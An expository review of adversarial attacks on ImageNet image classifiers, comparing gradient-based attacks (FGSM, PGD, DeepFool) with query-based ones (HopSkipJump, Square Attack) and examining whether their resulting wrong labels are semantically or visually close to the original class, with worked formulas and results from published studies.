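# Which classes gradient-based and gradient-free adversarial attacks end in, and what this shows about decision boundaries

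## Attacks on image classifiers and the classes they end in

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat", "laptop" or "pier". An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have known since about 2013 that deep networks are easy to fool this way, and they have mostly judged attacks by how often they succeed.

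An attack's success rate doesn't show which wrong class the model gave. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran seven attacks on one photograph of a mixing bowl, using the GoogLeNet network. The wrong labels included eggnog, thimble, wool and viaduct. The source class is the class the model gives the unchanged image (here, mixing bowl), and the resulting class is the wrong class it gives after the attack. A spread like this could come from how the attacks move through the space of images or from how the network has arranged its classes, and it is hard to tell which.

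### From pixels to a label

Most of this research uses the ImageNet dataset, and networks for it commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns this list into 1,000 raw scores called logits, one for each class, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It keeps their order, so the label doesn't change.

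Suppose a photograph of a tabby cat yields a logit of 9.0 for "tabby", 8.2 for "tiger cat", 6.5 for "Egyptian cat" and 1.0 for "laptop", with everything else lower. The source class is tabby and the runner-up class is tiger cat. The margin of a rival class $j$ over the source class $s$ is the difference between their logits $z$:

$$m_j(x) = z_j(x) - z_s(x)$$

That gives margins of −0.8 for tiger cat, −2.5 for Egyptian cat and −8.0 for laptop. The label changes once any of the 999 margins exceeds zero. If several do, the new label is the class with the largest margin, which need not be the first to cross zero. For example, an attack could push tiger cat to +0.5 early on, then continue and end in laptop at +3.

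*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines success almost the same way, but with probabilities instead of logits. This changes the size of the margin but not its sign.

Geometrically, each possible image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the points that share a label form a region. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their regions meet because the two classes tie for the highest logit. A tie lower in the ranking, such as between the 400th and 401st classes, does not form a decision boundary. A region has 999 potential neighbours, but it need not touch all of them, and the boundaries it does share may differ in extent.

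The last layer of the network computes the logit of each class from a list of features $h$, which the earlier layers extract from the image. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is the class's weight vector and $b_c$ is a constant. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space, but it is curved in pixel space because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

### What an attack aims for and how far it may go

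An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Definitions of "wrong" vary slightly. Chen and colleagues compare the new label with the model's original label, while *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks that work without access to the model's internals, compares it with the true label. The two definitions agree whenever the model classified the original image correctly, and most experiments use only such images.

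The attacker chooses the class that a successful targeted attack ends in, so the class itself is uninformative, but targeted attacks do show which classes can be reached. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) drew ten pairs of classes at random (including abacus and bannister, acorn and rhinoceros beetle, and broom and dingo) and tried to turn images of one class in each pair into the other on ten networks. Their gradient-based attack reached the target class in all 1,000 runs. Their evolutionary attack, which only queries the model, reached it with a probability of at least 0.999 in 716 of 1,000 runs, given up to 103,000 rounds of mutation and selection. So when an untargeted attack of either kind ends in a class close to the source, it is probably not because other classes were out of reach.

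Those runs had a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attack is allowed to make to the image. Two measures of the size of a change are standard. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In a toy image of four numbers, adding 0.03 to each number is a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. Adding 0.06 to only one number gives 0.06 for both norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 therefore allows only the first change, while any L2 budget allows both or neither.

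Chitic and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. If every number in a full-sized image changed by that much, the L2 norm would be about 12.2. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, allowed 38/255 for one of their two attacks, nearly five times as much, because they wanted many images that would also fool networks other than the one attacked. An attack with a larger budget can reach more class regions, so the resulting classes from experiments with different budgets are not directly comparable. Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that alters the label.

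### Gradients, scores and labels

Researchers usually group attacks by what the attacker can get from the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which is how fast a chosen output changes as each of the image's 150,528 numbers changes. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, which recur throughout this literature, both use such gradients.

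In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights and has to send it images and read its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides these attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning into score-based ones, which receive confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, which receive only the final label. Suya and colleagues add a case in between, where the model returns scores for only its top few classes. The difference matters for which class an attack ends in, because an attacker with full scores can see how every class's score changes, while one with only labels can see only when another class has overtaken the source class and which class it is.

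In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries to the target network while preparing the attack. The attacker computes gradients on a stand-in network and hopes that the altered image also fools the target. Ozbulak and colleagues studied images made this way, so the gradients came from one network and the resulting class came from another.

Many black-box attacks are not gradient-free, because the attacker can estimate a gradient from the model's replies. When the model returns scores, the simplest method is finite differences, in which the attacker nudges one number in the image, queries the model, and divides the change in score by the size of the nudge. Doing this for every number takes over 150,000 queries, so later methods nudge the image along random directions instead.

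HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, manages it with labels alone. It begins from an image that the model already misclassifies and runs a binary search between that image and the original, which finds a point $x$ on the decision boundary. Around this point it tries $B$ small random nudges $u_b$ of size $r$. Each reply counts as $\phi = +1$ if the label is wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it is still the source class. The estimate is the average of the nudges, weighted by these signs:

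$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + r\,u_b)\,u_b$$

The attack reverses the nudges that land back in the source region, then averages them with the nudges that land in the wrong region, so the average points across the boundary into the wrong region. Chen and colleagues prove that the average's expected direction approaches the direction of the margin's true gradient as the nudges shrink.

The older Boundary Attack also receives only labels. It proposes a random step that brings the image closer to the original, keeps the step if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discards it. Chen and colleagues say that discarding these steps wastes information, which HopSkipJump uses to estimate a direction.

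Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and divided the query-based ones into gradient-estimation attacks and gradient-free attacks. The gradient-free group covers random search, random walks and evolutionary methods. *Art-Attack* (2022) evolves a pattern of shapes over the image and distinguishes this method from finite-difference methods on the same basis.

| What the attacker receives | Computes or estimates a gradient | Only keeps changes that help |
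|---|---|---|
| Weights | PGD, DeepFool | |
| Scores | Finite differences | Evolutionary attacks, random search |
| Label only | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |

Strictly defined, a gradient-based attack computes gradients from the model's weights, and a gradient-free attack queries the model and keeps the changes that help. HopSkipJump fits neither definition. How to group it depends on what one thinks determines the class an attack ends in. If the direction in which the attack moves the image determines that class, HopSkipJump should behave like the gradient-based attacks, even though it doesn't use the weights.

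Suya and colleagues also report that gradient-estimation attacks do better when the task is to make the smallest possible change, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in the L-infinity norm. Researchers who pick the best attack of each type may therefore be comparing results from two different tasks.

### ImageNet's uneven classes

Whether a resulting class counts as "related" also depends on which classes are available. The standard ImageNet list has 1,000 classes and dates from a 2012 competition. It is still widely used, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call accuracy on it the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.

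The selection of ImageNet classes is lopsided. The organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds for the 2012 edition to test finer distinctions, as they explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports 118 dog breeds and three classes for people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Ozbulak and colleagues count 130 canine classes (including wolves, foxes and other wild relatives), 59 bird classes, 13 feline classes, and 410 classes for organisms overall.

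These counts affect how often an attack would end in a related class by chance. If an attack on a canine image picked one of the other 999 classes at random, it would land on another canine about 13% of the time. The equivalent figure is 1.2% for felines and 41% for organisms. A change from one canine to another is therefore weaker evidence of closeness than a change from one feline to another, and a change from one organism to another is weaker still.

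Some ImageNet classes barely differ. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) dispute the organisers' description of the classes as having no overlap, which referred to choosing them so that none sits above another in the hierarchy. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglass" and "sunglasses", whose pictures show the same object. When they ran OpenCLIP, a general-purpose vision model, on the training images for "laptop", it labelled 44.6% of them "notebook" and only 35.8% "laptop". An attack that moves an image between two nearly identical classes shows very little about the model's weaknesses.

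Volkov and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 33.3% of the images deserved more than one label. One picture officially labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. If an attack changed its label to "T-shirt", the new class would seem unrelated to the original label even though the picture contains a T-shirt.

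### Measuring how close two classes are

Researchers have used several measures of closeness between source and resulting class, and they do not measure the same thing.

The rank on the clean image is the position of the resulting class when the classes are ordered by their logits before the attack, so the runner-up has rank 2. Ozbulak and colleagues count how often the resulting class was already in the top five. Rank is specific to each image, so the same two classes can be close on one photograph and far apart on another. It orders logits and does not directly measure distance in pixels. Mopuri and colleagues instead use rank to measure how far the source class falls after the attack. A source class can fall to rank 300 even when the attack ends in the runner-up.

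**Shared WordNet group.** This measure records whether both classes fall under the same heading, such as "canine" or "bird". The result depends on how broad the heading is. Ozbulak and colleagues use nested groups from "organism" down to "crustacean", whereas *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts all 1,000 labels into 11 groups and presents an attack that must end in a different group from the one it starts in.

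**Wu-Palmer similarity.** This turns position in the hierarchy into a number. Let $d$ be the depth of an entry, counted from the top, and let $c$ be the deepest entry that lies above both $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a) + d(b)}$$

Two classes at depth 10 score 0.8 if they diverge at depth 8 and 0.3 if they diverge at depth 3. Mopuri and colleagues found that half of all ImageNet class pairs score above 0.4. They treat a change of label as a serious confusion of meaning only when the pair scores below 0.7, as 95% of pairs do.

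**Cosine between final-layer weights.** WordNet has no information about appearance, so Mopuri and colleagues took a measure of visual similarity from the network itself. They treat each class's weight vector as its template and compute the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

A high value means that largely the same features raise both logits. In GoogLeNet, 95% of class pairs score below 0.1, and the values were very similar across the four networks tested. The measure reflects context as well as shape. For example, "eggnog" and "mixing bowl" score 0.25 because almost every picture of eggnog includes a bowl.

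The measures can contradict each other. Mopuri and colleagues show a case in which DeepFool made a network confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two classes are unrelated by WordNet, since a coral is an animal and a jackfruit is a fruit. No narrow WordNet group holds both, and their Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.46 is ordinary for two arbitrary classes. However, the two classes' weight vectors have a cosine of 0.23, more than twice the level that 95% of pairs stay under, and the class the attack ended in had ranked second on the clean image, which is as close as possible by rank. Both objects have a knobbly, repeating surface, and the network learned its classes from pictures alone.

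According to Mopuri and colleagues, such cases are not very common, and the top-ranked classes are usually similar in both meaning and appearance. Still, WordNet is better for judging how bad a mistake would seem to a person, while rank and cosine are more useful for studying how the classifier has arranged its classes.

### The common account and four explanations

DeepFool uses gradients, but its attack on the coral image ended in the runner-up class. This fits poorly with the common account, in which attacks that use the model's gradients can end in classes unrelated to the source, while attacks that search by querying the model stay near it. There are four possible explanations of where attacks end.

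One explanation, which supports the first half of the account, is that following a gradient lowers the source class's score regardless of which other class gains, so the image can end in a class that has little to do with the original. The second half rests on the idea that a search which keeps only small, helpful changes will tend to cross the nearest boundary, and that a similar class usually lies behind it. A third explanation is that the stopping point matters more than the gradient. A minimum-distance attack seeks the smallest change that alters the label, so it ends close to the source, while a budget-exhausting attack keeps raising the model's error until its budget or steps run out, so it can travel much further. The last explanation is that ImageNet has so many very similar classes, and networks give them such similar scores, that both kinds of attack should often end among them.

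## The case that following the gradient leads to unrelated classes

The standard gradient attacks raise the model's error on the correct class without specifying which wrong class to reach, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). On the view that gradients lead to unrelated classes, an attack that keeps raising this error should often end in one, because most of the 999 wrong classes have little to do with the source.

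Whether it does depends on which way the gradient points, both at the first step and later on.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $J$, a number that grows as the model becomes less sure of the source class $s$. Every number in the image then moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

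$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, s))$$

The method assumes that the network is roughly linear near the image, so that many tiny effects add up. Suppose that changing any one of the image's 150,528 numbers by a full unit would shift a margin by 0.001. Changing all of them by 0.03, each in the direction that raises the margin, would raise it by about 4.5. That is more than enough to overcome the margin of −0.8 between tiger cat and tabby in the earlier example.

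Kurakin and colleagues split FGSM's single long step into many short ones, which gives the basic iterative method (BIM). Each step changes every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 and clips any value that has moved further from its original than the budget allows. The attacker recomputes the gradient from the changed image after each step. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel value of 100 can move between 92 and 108, and their rule sets the number of steps at 10. A pixel value can reverse direction between steps if its gradient changes sign, which is impossible in FGSM.

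BIM's extra gradients make a practical difference. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on Inception v3, BIM did better than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels. FGSM halved the accuracy at a budget of only 2 levels, then made little further progress until the budget passed 32. Accuracy approached zero only near 128 levels, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either, so a strange label at that budget would be little evidence about the classifier.

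Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure as BIM. After each step, the attacker "projects" the image by moving it back to the nearest point within the budget, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as BIM's clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also started the attack from random points within the budget. They tried 100,000 starting points per image on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The final losses were almost equal, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Two runs with almost equal losses could therefore end in different classes.

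In their standard form, BIM and PGD don't stop when the label changes, so the image can leave the first wrong class it reaches.

### Which way the gradient points

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the source class's probability:

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_s = -z_s + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The best point in favour of this view is that the loss depends only on $p_s$, the probability of the original class. If the probability of "tabby" falls to 0.1, the loss is 2.3, whether the other 0.9 went to "tiger cat" or to "laptop".

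The gradient is less neutral. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

$$\nabla \text{CE} = (p_s - 1)\nabla z_s + \sum_{k \neq s} p_k \nabla z_k$$

All the probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_s$ equals the sum of the rivals' probabilities. Substituting that sum and grouping the terms by class gives

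$$\nabla \text{CE} = \sum_{k \neq s} p_k (\nabla z_k - \nabla z_s)$$

Each bracket is the gradient of one rival's margin. The attack combines these 999 gradients, weighting each by the rival's current probability, and the formula has no term for similarity.

But on a clean image, the probabilities are very unequal. In the tabby example, leaving aside the other 996 classes, tiger cat gets 84.5% of the weight, Egyptian cat 15.4% and laptop 0.06%. So the first step points mostly towards the runner-up, which is usually a similar class.

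This effect is stronger in more confident networks. Doubling every logit in the example raises tiger cat's share to 97%. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization (2019)* describes the limiting case, in which the gradient becomes a "label-flip" vector in logit space that raises one class and lowers another.

Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all logits by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged. It does change the gradient. If we divide the logits in the example by 10, the network becomes less confident, and tiger cat has only about twice the weight of laptop. If the remaining 996 classes have original logits near zero, together they outweigh tiger cat by more than 400 to 1. Following the gradient then mostly lowers "tabby" and raises a blend of all the other classes. The same attack could therefore end in different classes on two networks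 with exactly the same decision boundaries.

The scale of the logits also affects attacks in practice. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose predictions were so confident that its computed gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD barely worked on it until they divided the logits by a constant.

Taking the sign of the gradient also gives low-probability classes slightly more influence than their weights alone would. Where tiger cat contributes almost nothing to a pixel's gradient, the other classes determine the sign, and the pixel still moves by the full step.

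### How an unrelated class could take over

In a perfectly linear network, an attack should usually end in the runner-up class. Suppose that the classes' weight vectors in the last layer all have length 1, that the cosine between tabby's and tiger cat's is 0.25, and that laptop's is at right angles to both. If an attack subtracts the tabby vector from the tiger cat vector and adds $t$ times the difference to the features, tiger cat's logit rises by $0.75t$, tabby's falls by $0.75t$ and laptop's doesn't change. Laptop gains on tabby only because tabby's logit is falling, and it gains half as fast as tiger cat does. By the time laptop's logit equaled tabby's, tiger cat's would be about 15 higher.

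The argument for unrelated classes is stronger if the attack mainly removes the source class's features. Similar classes share some of those features, so their scores fall too. In the same toy network, moving a distance $t$ directly against tabby's vector lowers tabby's score by $t$ and tiger cat's by $0.25t$, while laptop's again doesn't change. Laptop now gains on tabby faster than tiger cat does.

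Even so, tiger cat starts so far ahead of laptop that it overtakes tabby at $t = 1.07$, while laptop doesn't pass tiger cat until $t = 28.8$. To end in laptop, the attack would have to travel 27 times as far as it needs to change the label.

Real networks aren't linear over such distances, so an attack has more chances to end in other classes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks (2019)* tested the linearity assumption behind FGSM by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a line through the image. An image and its FGSM version were in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The first gradient is therefore a poor guide to where a long step will end. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger successful changes to the image aligned less with the first gradient, and some pointed partly against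 it.

The gradient can also keep an attack moving towards the same wrong class. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks (2020)* examines the cross-entropy gradient separately in regions where the network is confident of different classes. Once the network is nearly certain of a wrong class $r$, the weight on $r$ is close to 1 and the formula reduces to $\nabla z_r - \nabla z_s$, so the attack keeps strengthening $r$. Another wrong class is most likely to overtake the leading one while several still have similar probabilities. Later changes depend on the network's curvature happening to favour another class.

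The mathematics therefore allows unrelated classes without making them the expected result. How often they occur is a question for experiments.

### Seven attacks on four networks

Mopuri and colleagues ran their seven attacks on CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks had classified correctly. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used an iterative version of FGSM that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) search for a small change that alters the label, and two universal attacks each add one fixed pattern to every image. All the attacks except DeepFool and C&W were limited to changes of 10 brightness levels.

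Their first measure is how far the source class falls in rank. For values of $K$ between 1 and 100, they calculated the share of images on which the source class dropped below rank $K$, then took the area under the resulting curve as a score. A score near 1 means the source class left the top 100 on nearly every image.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
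| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Iterative FGSM, least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Universal (UAP) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, made without data (GD-UAP) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C&W | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool never pushed a source class below rank 3, and it almost always just swapped the top two classes. PGD was at the other extreme, pushing source classes far down the ranking. The table measures the source class's rank after the attack, so it doesn't show whether PGD ends in distant classes. The cross-entropy formula predicts a steep fall whichever class PGD ends in, because each of its 999 terms pushes the source class down.

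The score also combines distance with success rate. An image on which the attack fails counts as having no fall, so FGSM's 0.19 on ResNet-152 partly reflects failed attacks.

The study's other two measures do concern the new label. The semantic measure is the share of images that end in a class with a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.7 to the source class. The visual measure is the share that end in a class whose weight vector has a cosine similarity below 0.1 with the source's. PGD and FGSM scored higher than DeepFool and C&W on both. FGSM scored higher on the semantic measure than its modest success rate would suggest. Among the attacks tailored to each image, the one aimed at the least likely class scored highest on the semantic measure, as expected given its distant target. These results support the view better than the table does.

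This support is limited, though, because the 95% of class pairs that fall below each threshold all count as equally unrelated. On VGG-19, Mopuri and colleagues also tried lower semantic thresholds, under which only more distant classes count as unrelated. The scores then fell until they barely differed between attacks. Much of PGD's excess over DeepFool therefore seems to come from moderately distant classes.

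The measures also disagree about the networks. ResNet-152 had the smallest semantic damage of the four and the largest visual damage.

Mopuri and colleagues then tested 800 images from 117 dog classes on GoogLeNet. Attacks tailored to each image very often changed the predicted class from one dog breed to another. They conclude that PGD achieves its success rate of over 85% by confusing visually similar, fine-grained classes. A class chosen at random would be another dog only 11.6% of the time, so this is strong evidence that PGD does not end in arbitrary classes, at least when it starts from a dog.

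Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced BIM in 2016, worried that untargeted gradient attacks on ImageNet could end too close to the source class, producing uninteresting mistakes such as one breed of sled dog for another. They devised the least-likely-class attack to get more interesting ones.

The table's score of 0.02 for C&W comes from one setting of the attack and could be higher at another. Mopuri and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, which controls the size of the attack's steps, increased its scores on all three measures. They settled on a learning rate of 0.1 because higher values visibly distorted the images.

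None of the seven attacks searches by querying the model, so the study can show that some gradient-based attacks end further away than others, but it can't compare them with gradient-free attacks.

### Where the new label ranked before the attack

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) recorded the old label's rank after the attack and the new label's rank on the clean image, for every image that changed class. If the new label were chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes, its rank on the clean image would average 501.

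The paper that introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) compared it with PGD on 5,000 ImageNet-style images from a 2017 competition, using a budget of 4 levels and five steps. It ran PGD with three losses: cross-entropy, the C&W margin loss, and a loss that targets the least likely class. The margin loss is the highest rival logit minus the source's, so it follows only the leading rival. The table gives the mean rank of the new label on the clean image.

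| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | PGD, least likely class | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57 | 6 | 540 | 433 |
| ResNet-152 | 21 | 5 | 594 | 413 |
| Inception-v3 | 62 | 22 | 599 | 550 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 75 | 45 | 314 | 493 |
| PNASNet-Large | 124 | 59 | 319 | 474 |

PGD with cross-entropy ended in classes much closer to the source than randomly chosen classes would be. The mean ranks may even exaggerate the distance, because a few extreme cases can raise them. ResNet-152's mean rank of 21 could arise if 96% of images ended in the runner-up and the other 4% in classes ranked around 470.

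On ResNet-152, PGD with cross-entropy pushed the source class down to rank 247 on average and replaced it with a class that had started at an average rank of 21. The source class fell much further than the new class rose, which confirms that the source class's fall, which Mopuri and colleagues scored, is a poor measure of the distance to the new class.

The most useful comparison in the table is between the first two columns. The cross-entropy attack ended in classes that had ranked 1.7 to 9.3 times as far down as those the margin-loss attack ended in. Both attacks use gradients, with the same budget and number of steps, so access to the gradient can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that cross-entropy spreads its push over all rival classes. However, the formula that Ganeshan and colleagues give for the margin loss has a cut-off at zero, so depending on how they applied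 it, the margin-loss attack may instead have stopped once the label changed.

They also varied the budget on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that trains on attacked images. Going from 8 levels and five steps to 16 levels and ten steps nearly doubled the mean rank for cross-entropy, from 22 to 42, but raised it only from 11 to 12 for the margin version. Some of the cross-entropy increase could come from images that only the larger budget fooled, since PGD's success rate with that loss also rose, from 85% to 97%. Still, a larger budget seems to move a cross-entropy attack further down the ranking, with little effect on an attack that follows the leading rival.

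FDA is the best evidence that a gradient-based attack can end in unrelated classes. In each layer, it weakens internal signals that are above average and strengthens those below, on the rough assumption that strong signals support the current label. It does not use the class scores. Before the attack, the resulting classes had ranked between 413 and 550 on average, about what chance would give.

This fits the toy network, where an attack must erase what the source shares with its neighbours to reach an unrelated class. Ganeshan and colleagues compared the features just before the last layer of ResNet-152 with and without an attack, at a budget of 8 levels. The cosine distance was 0.37 for PGD with the margin loss, 0.49 for PGD with cross-entropy and 0.81 for FDA. The more an untargeted attack disturbed the features, the further the final class was from the source. The three attacks ranked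 in the same order on Inception-v3.

### Labels along a single gradient

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) computed the gradient for a photograph of an anemone fish on VGG-16. They moved the image along that gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded the label that each of five networks gave at each point. Their loss differs from cross-entropy, but both depend only on the source class's probability, so their gradients point the same way.

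When the fish image was moved along the gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". Fish and fruit are far apart in WordNet, but the fish's colour may well explain the label. In that case, "orange" is close to the fish in appearance, much as jackfruit was to brain coral.

Each network gave between 9 and 21 different labels across the whole plane, at most 2.1% of the 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues say this partly explains why one-step attacks rarely reach a chosen target. It is also evidence against the idea that an untargeted attack can end in any class, although an iterative attack isn't confined to one plane and this was only one photograph. Far from the original image, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets.

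A larger test used 100 images and an iterative attack on VGG-16, with a root-mean-square change of about 22 levels per pixel. When two networks both misclassified one of these images, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 0.1% for random choices. So even after a large change to the image, the resulting class depends a good deal on how the networks have arranged their classes. It also depends on the details of each network, since the two still disagreed in most cases.

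All these figures for untargeted attacks come from convolutional networks of 2018 or earlier. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models (2025)* measures the distance in meaning between the true label and the label after an attack on three networks, including the newer EfficientNetV2-B0. It covers five attacks, including PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from queries. But these attacks are targeted at either the most or the least similar class, so the distances largely reflect the choice of target.

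## The case that search without gradients stays near the original class

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to change the image, query the model and see whether the change helped. Most random changes help very little, so the source class's lead over the other classes shrinks slowly. The first class to overtake it should then be one that scored nearly as high at the start, and many of these attacks stop as soon as the top class changes. For the photograph of a tabby cat, the result would usually be "tiger cat".

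This argument depends on the attack selecting among its random changes. Without this selection, random changes are inefficient and surprisingly bad at finding the nearest class.

### How far random noise has to go

Suppose that the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the image. The shortest route runs straight at it, along a direction $n$ at right angles to the boundary. An attack that moves along some other direction $v$ reaches the boundary after a distance of

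$$t = \frac{r}{|v \cdot n|}$$

where $v$ and $n$ both have length 1. In $d$ dimensions, a random $v$ typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given $n$, so $t$ is around $r\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Random noise therefore has to be hundreds of times as large as the best change before it alters the label.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove bounds of this form for linear classifiers. The factor of 388 is only a typical value, because some random directions point towards a boundary and others run almost parallel to it. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, their lower bound comes to 68 times the shortest distance, with 99% probability.

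For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary between two classes is smooth and nearly flat. They measure its curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction, their proof requires this ball's radius to be at least $5d$ times the image's distance from the boundary, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For an ImageNet image, that is about 750,000 times the distance. The rule may well hold for more curved boundaries, and they report that their estimates were very accurate on several deep networks.

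The same geometry shows why noise is a poor way to find the nearest class. Two rival classes might have flat boundaries at right angles to each other, one twice as far from the image as the other. A random line through the image, followed in both directions, would then meet the farther boundary first about 30% of the time, because it happens to point more directly at that boundary. ImageNet has hundreds of more distant rivals, which makes the combined chance of meeting one of them first higher.

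Choosing among many random directions largely removes this randomness. Fawzi and colleagues consider an attacker who finds the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. That change is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best change overall, so restricting the search to 1% of the dimensions makes it about 10 times as long. The factor also varies much less. In the case they plot, with 250 or more dimensions, the factor for any one boundary has at least an 80% probability of being within about 15% of $\sqrt{d/m}$. The distances to all the boundaries therefore grow by roughly the same factor, and the nearest boundary usually remains the nearest.

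A search that tries many random changes and combines the helpful ones does something similar. If it comes close to the best available change, it should reach a nearby class much more reliably than noise would. But attacks differ in what counts as helpful.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define a helpful change as one that reduces the source class's lead over its strongest rival:

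$$L = z_s - \max_{k \neq s} z_k$$

The version for an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full $\epsilon$. It then picks a random square in the image and, for each colour, sets the whole square to either $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below its original values. If this reduces the original class's lead, the attack keeps the square, and otherwise it discards it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack stops at the first wrong label.

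Because the loss includes only the strongest rival, it tends to favour classes that are already close. In the tabby example, the lead over tiger cat is 0.8. A square that raises tiger cat's logit by 0.2 reduces the lead, so the attack keeps it. A square that raises laptop's logit by 5 and changes nothing else leaves the lead at 0.8, so the attack discards it. Laptop can win only if its logit rises as a side effect of other changes, or if a single square raises it above tiger cat's.

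This filter is weaker when the model returns probabilities instead of logits, so the attack is less selective about which rival it helps. If laptop's logit rises by 5, both cats lose a little probability. Tabby's lead over tiger cat falls from 0.360 to 0.348 (leaving aside the other 996 classes), so the attack would keep the square.

The opening stripes are a bigger problem for the idea that the attack stays close. They use nearly the whole budget at once. With a budget of 8/255, they move the image an L2 distance of up to 12.2 before the attack tries its first square. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them, so the most likely wrong class on the striped image may not be the most likely wrong class on the clean one. If the stripes alone change the label, the search has no effect on which class the attack ends in.

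If Square Attack ends in nearby classes, the likely reasons are its loss and its stopping rule, which it shares with DeepFool. Small steps through image space can't explain it.

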